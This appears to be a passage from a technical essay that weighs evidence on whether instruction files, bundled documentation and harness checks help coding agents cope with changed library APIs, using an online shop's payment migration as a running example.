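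The evidence is mixed on whether instruction files reduce agents' running time and output. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that average running time and output fell by about 20% when agents had an instruction file. Osmani writes in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* that the comparison covered 124 real pull requests. An instruction file can save work by telling the agent which command to run, or add work by asking for extra checks, so the average depends on what the developers wrote.

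*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with no project guide, with a guide in every prompt, and with a wiki to consult on demand. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had a 43% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. The failures are more informative, because in the near misses that Khatri examined, the agent had the knowledge it needed but made a design mistake or introduced a bug.

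Documentation also barely changed an agent's success rate on a benchmark for Ruby on Rails, a long-established web framework. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna the Rails guides and reference pages, and it used Rails' own functions more often. Letting it reason for longer raised its score from 73% to about 86%. The hidden tests accepted any code that behaved correctly, so they did not penalise an agent for writing its own version of something Rails already provides. A company that has to maintain the code might still prefer Rails' own functions.

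These results are easier to reconcile if documentation helps mainly when it contains information the agent can't remember or work out from the code. Documentation for new Next.js functions, Google's replacement libraries and the payments library in the running example contains such information. A guide to a project whose code the agent can already read often doesn't. In the earlier notation, $p_1-p_0$ is large when the documentation contains such information and close to zero when it doesn't.

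### Documentation matched to the installed version

Vercel has since applied its findings to Next.js, whose installed package now includes the documentation for its version. According to the Next.js guide for coding agents, from version 16.3 the development server also adds a short note to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent. The note warns that functions may differ from those in the model's training data and tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code.

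This note contains a folder path but no index, so it is much shorter than the text Vercel tested in January, and the 100% result doesn't apply to it directly. Next.js has also withdrawn its Agent Skills for general framework knowledge but kept others for multi-step procedures.

Agents may overlook bundled documentation if nothing directs them to it. In a test by the developers of Next.js, Claude Opus 4.8 had to move a project to a new caching system without a pointer to the bundled documentation. It inspected the framework's internal code and never read the documentation. In another migration, the agent met three of six requirements both with and without the documentation, and all six with an Agent Skill that set out the procedure. These scores are weak evidence because the developers kept only one run of each set-up, but an agent may well need more than reference pages to carry out a procedure.

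The latest public results from Next.js suggest that many agents need less help than the one Vercel tested in January. Five of the 16 current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, pass every test without the extra documentation. Ten others gain 7 to 18 points with it, and the remaining one scores 96% either way.

These gains may be larger than users would see in everyday use. A test counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, and the score with documentation appears to add newly passed tests to those already passed. If so, the score can't fall when documentation is added, and it benefits from the extra attempts. Even if the documentation were useless, an agent with a 10% chance of passing a test on each attempt would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts and a 57% chance in eight.

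### Repairs for the online shop

The shop's agent has to replace `charge()` with `create_payment()` and discover that amounts are now in cents. The simplest fix is a standing instruction to check the version of any outside library and read its migration guide before changing calls to it. This makes the agent willing to consult documentation and, if the instruction names the source to use, somewhat better at it. The instruction adds only a sentence to the context, but the agent will spend time on pages it doesn't need unless the shop limits the rule to recent upgrades. The instruction also can't help if a firewall blocks the guide.

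An index shows the agent where the guide is, so the agent needs less skill to find it. An 8 KB index is roughly 2,500 tokens. At the price Lee and colleagues give for text that Sonnet 5.5 has already processed, including it in 100 calls to the model costs about five cents. Indexes of that size for 50 libraries would cost $2.50 over the same 100 calls and fill 125,000 tokens of context, so the shop would do better with one line per library that points to a separate index.

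Bundled documentation supplies the information itself, in the right version and without a network. It takes up no context until the agent opens it, but the library's maintainers have to write and ship it, and most of the Java libraries that Monno and colleagues checked have no separate migration guide. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent followed a reference from one document to another, so the entry for `create_payment()` should mention cents directly instead of referring to a page about currencies.

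A lookup triggered by an error comes when the agent already has evidence that something is wrong. The harness can add a link to the migration guide when Python reports that `charge()` is missing. The maintainers could also keep a `charge()` function that only raises an error, with the message that `create_payment()` has replaced it and takes cents. Next.js does something similar for certain errors, with a list of possible fixes and a link to a page about each. This adds almost no overhead until an error occurs. However, if the maintainers had kept the function's name and changed only the unit, there would be no error to trigger a lookup.

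A required check before editing doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to consult documentation. The shop could enforce the check with a hook, a small program like the ones IQuest uses against copying. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks a call, the model can try again with a corrected one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that refuses to edit a file the agent hasn't read in the current session. The shop could likewise refuse edits to its payment code until the agent has opened the version 5 guide.

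Such a check can confirm that the agent opened the page, but not that it understood the contents. The check can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing code, but stopped enforcing this rule once a program it relied on was missing.

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of a required documentation check. The nearest figures come from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which tested rules that make an agent check its work again before finishing. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish raised costs to between 1.48 and 1.76 times the baseline. Asking for the check earlier raised them to only 1.13 to 1.20 times the baseline and improved scores by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks. Opening one migration guide should take far less work than checking a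 whole solution.

| Repair | Willingness | Skill | Information | Main cost | Could it catch the silent change to cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Yes | A little, if it names a source | No | Unnecessary lookups | Yes, if the agent can reach the guide |
| Index | Partly, as a reminder | Helps to find the page | Only its location | About 2,500 tokens in every call | Yes, if the agent opens the page |
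| Bundled documentation | No | Removes the choice of version | Yes | Maintainers' work | Yes, if the agent reads it |
| Lookup triggered by an error | Yes, after an error | Helps to find the page | If the message includes it | Very little until an error occurs | Only if something else causes an error |
| Required check before editing | Not needed | Helps if the message names the page | No | Extra turns and upkeep | Yes, for libraries the rule covers |

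For the shop, a bundled guide and a one-line pointer to it would probably be enough. A required check makes sense for payment code, where a mistake is expensive and the tests may not detect it, but would be a nuisance across the whole project.

### What an easy repair would imply

If a short note is enough to make an agent read the right page, the effect of offline training on its habits matters little in projects that have such a note. The agent must still be able to understand and apply the documentation, as Vercel's agent could with local files. Web search is harder because the agent has to choose between pages and reject those for the wrong version, and the BeyondSWE failures show that instructions don't always get agents to do this.

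This fix also depends on someone knowing where it is needed. Vercel knew which functions were new and wrote the note to cover them. The shop may use hundreds of libraries, most of whose maintainers have written no such note, and the agent could still miss a silent change in any of them. A general instruction to check documentation covers every library, but many of the lookups will find nothing new.

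A successful fix doesn't show why the agent needed it. A reminder could work equally well for an agent that lost the habit of consulting documentation in offline training, one that never had it, and one that is too confident in its memory. The Next.js team could fix its part of the problem without knowing which of these was the cause, but a company deciding whether to pay for documentation access in training needs to know.
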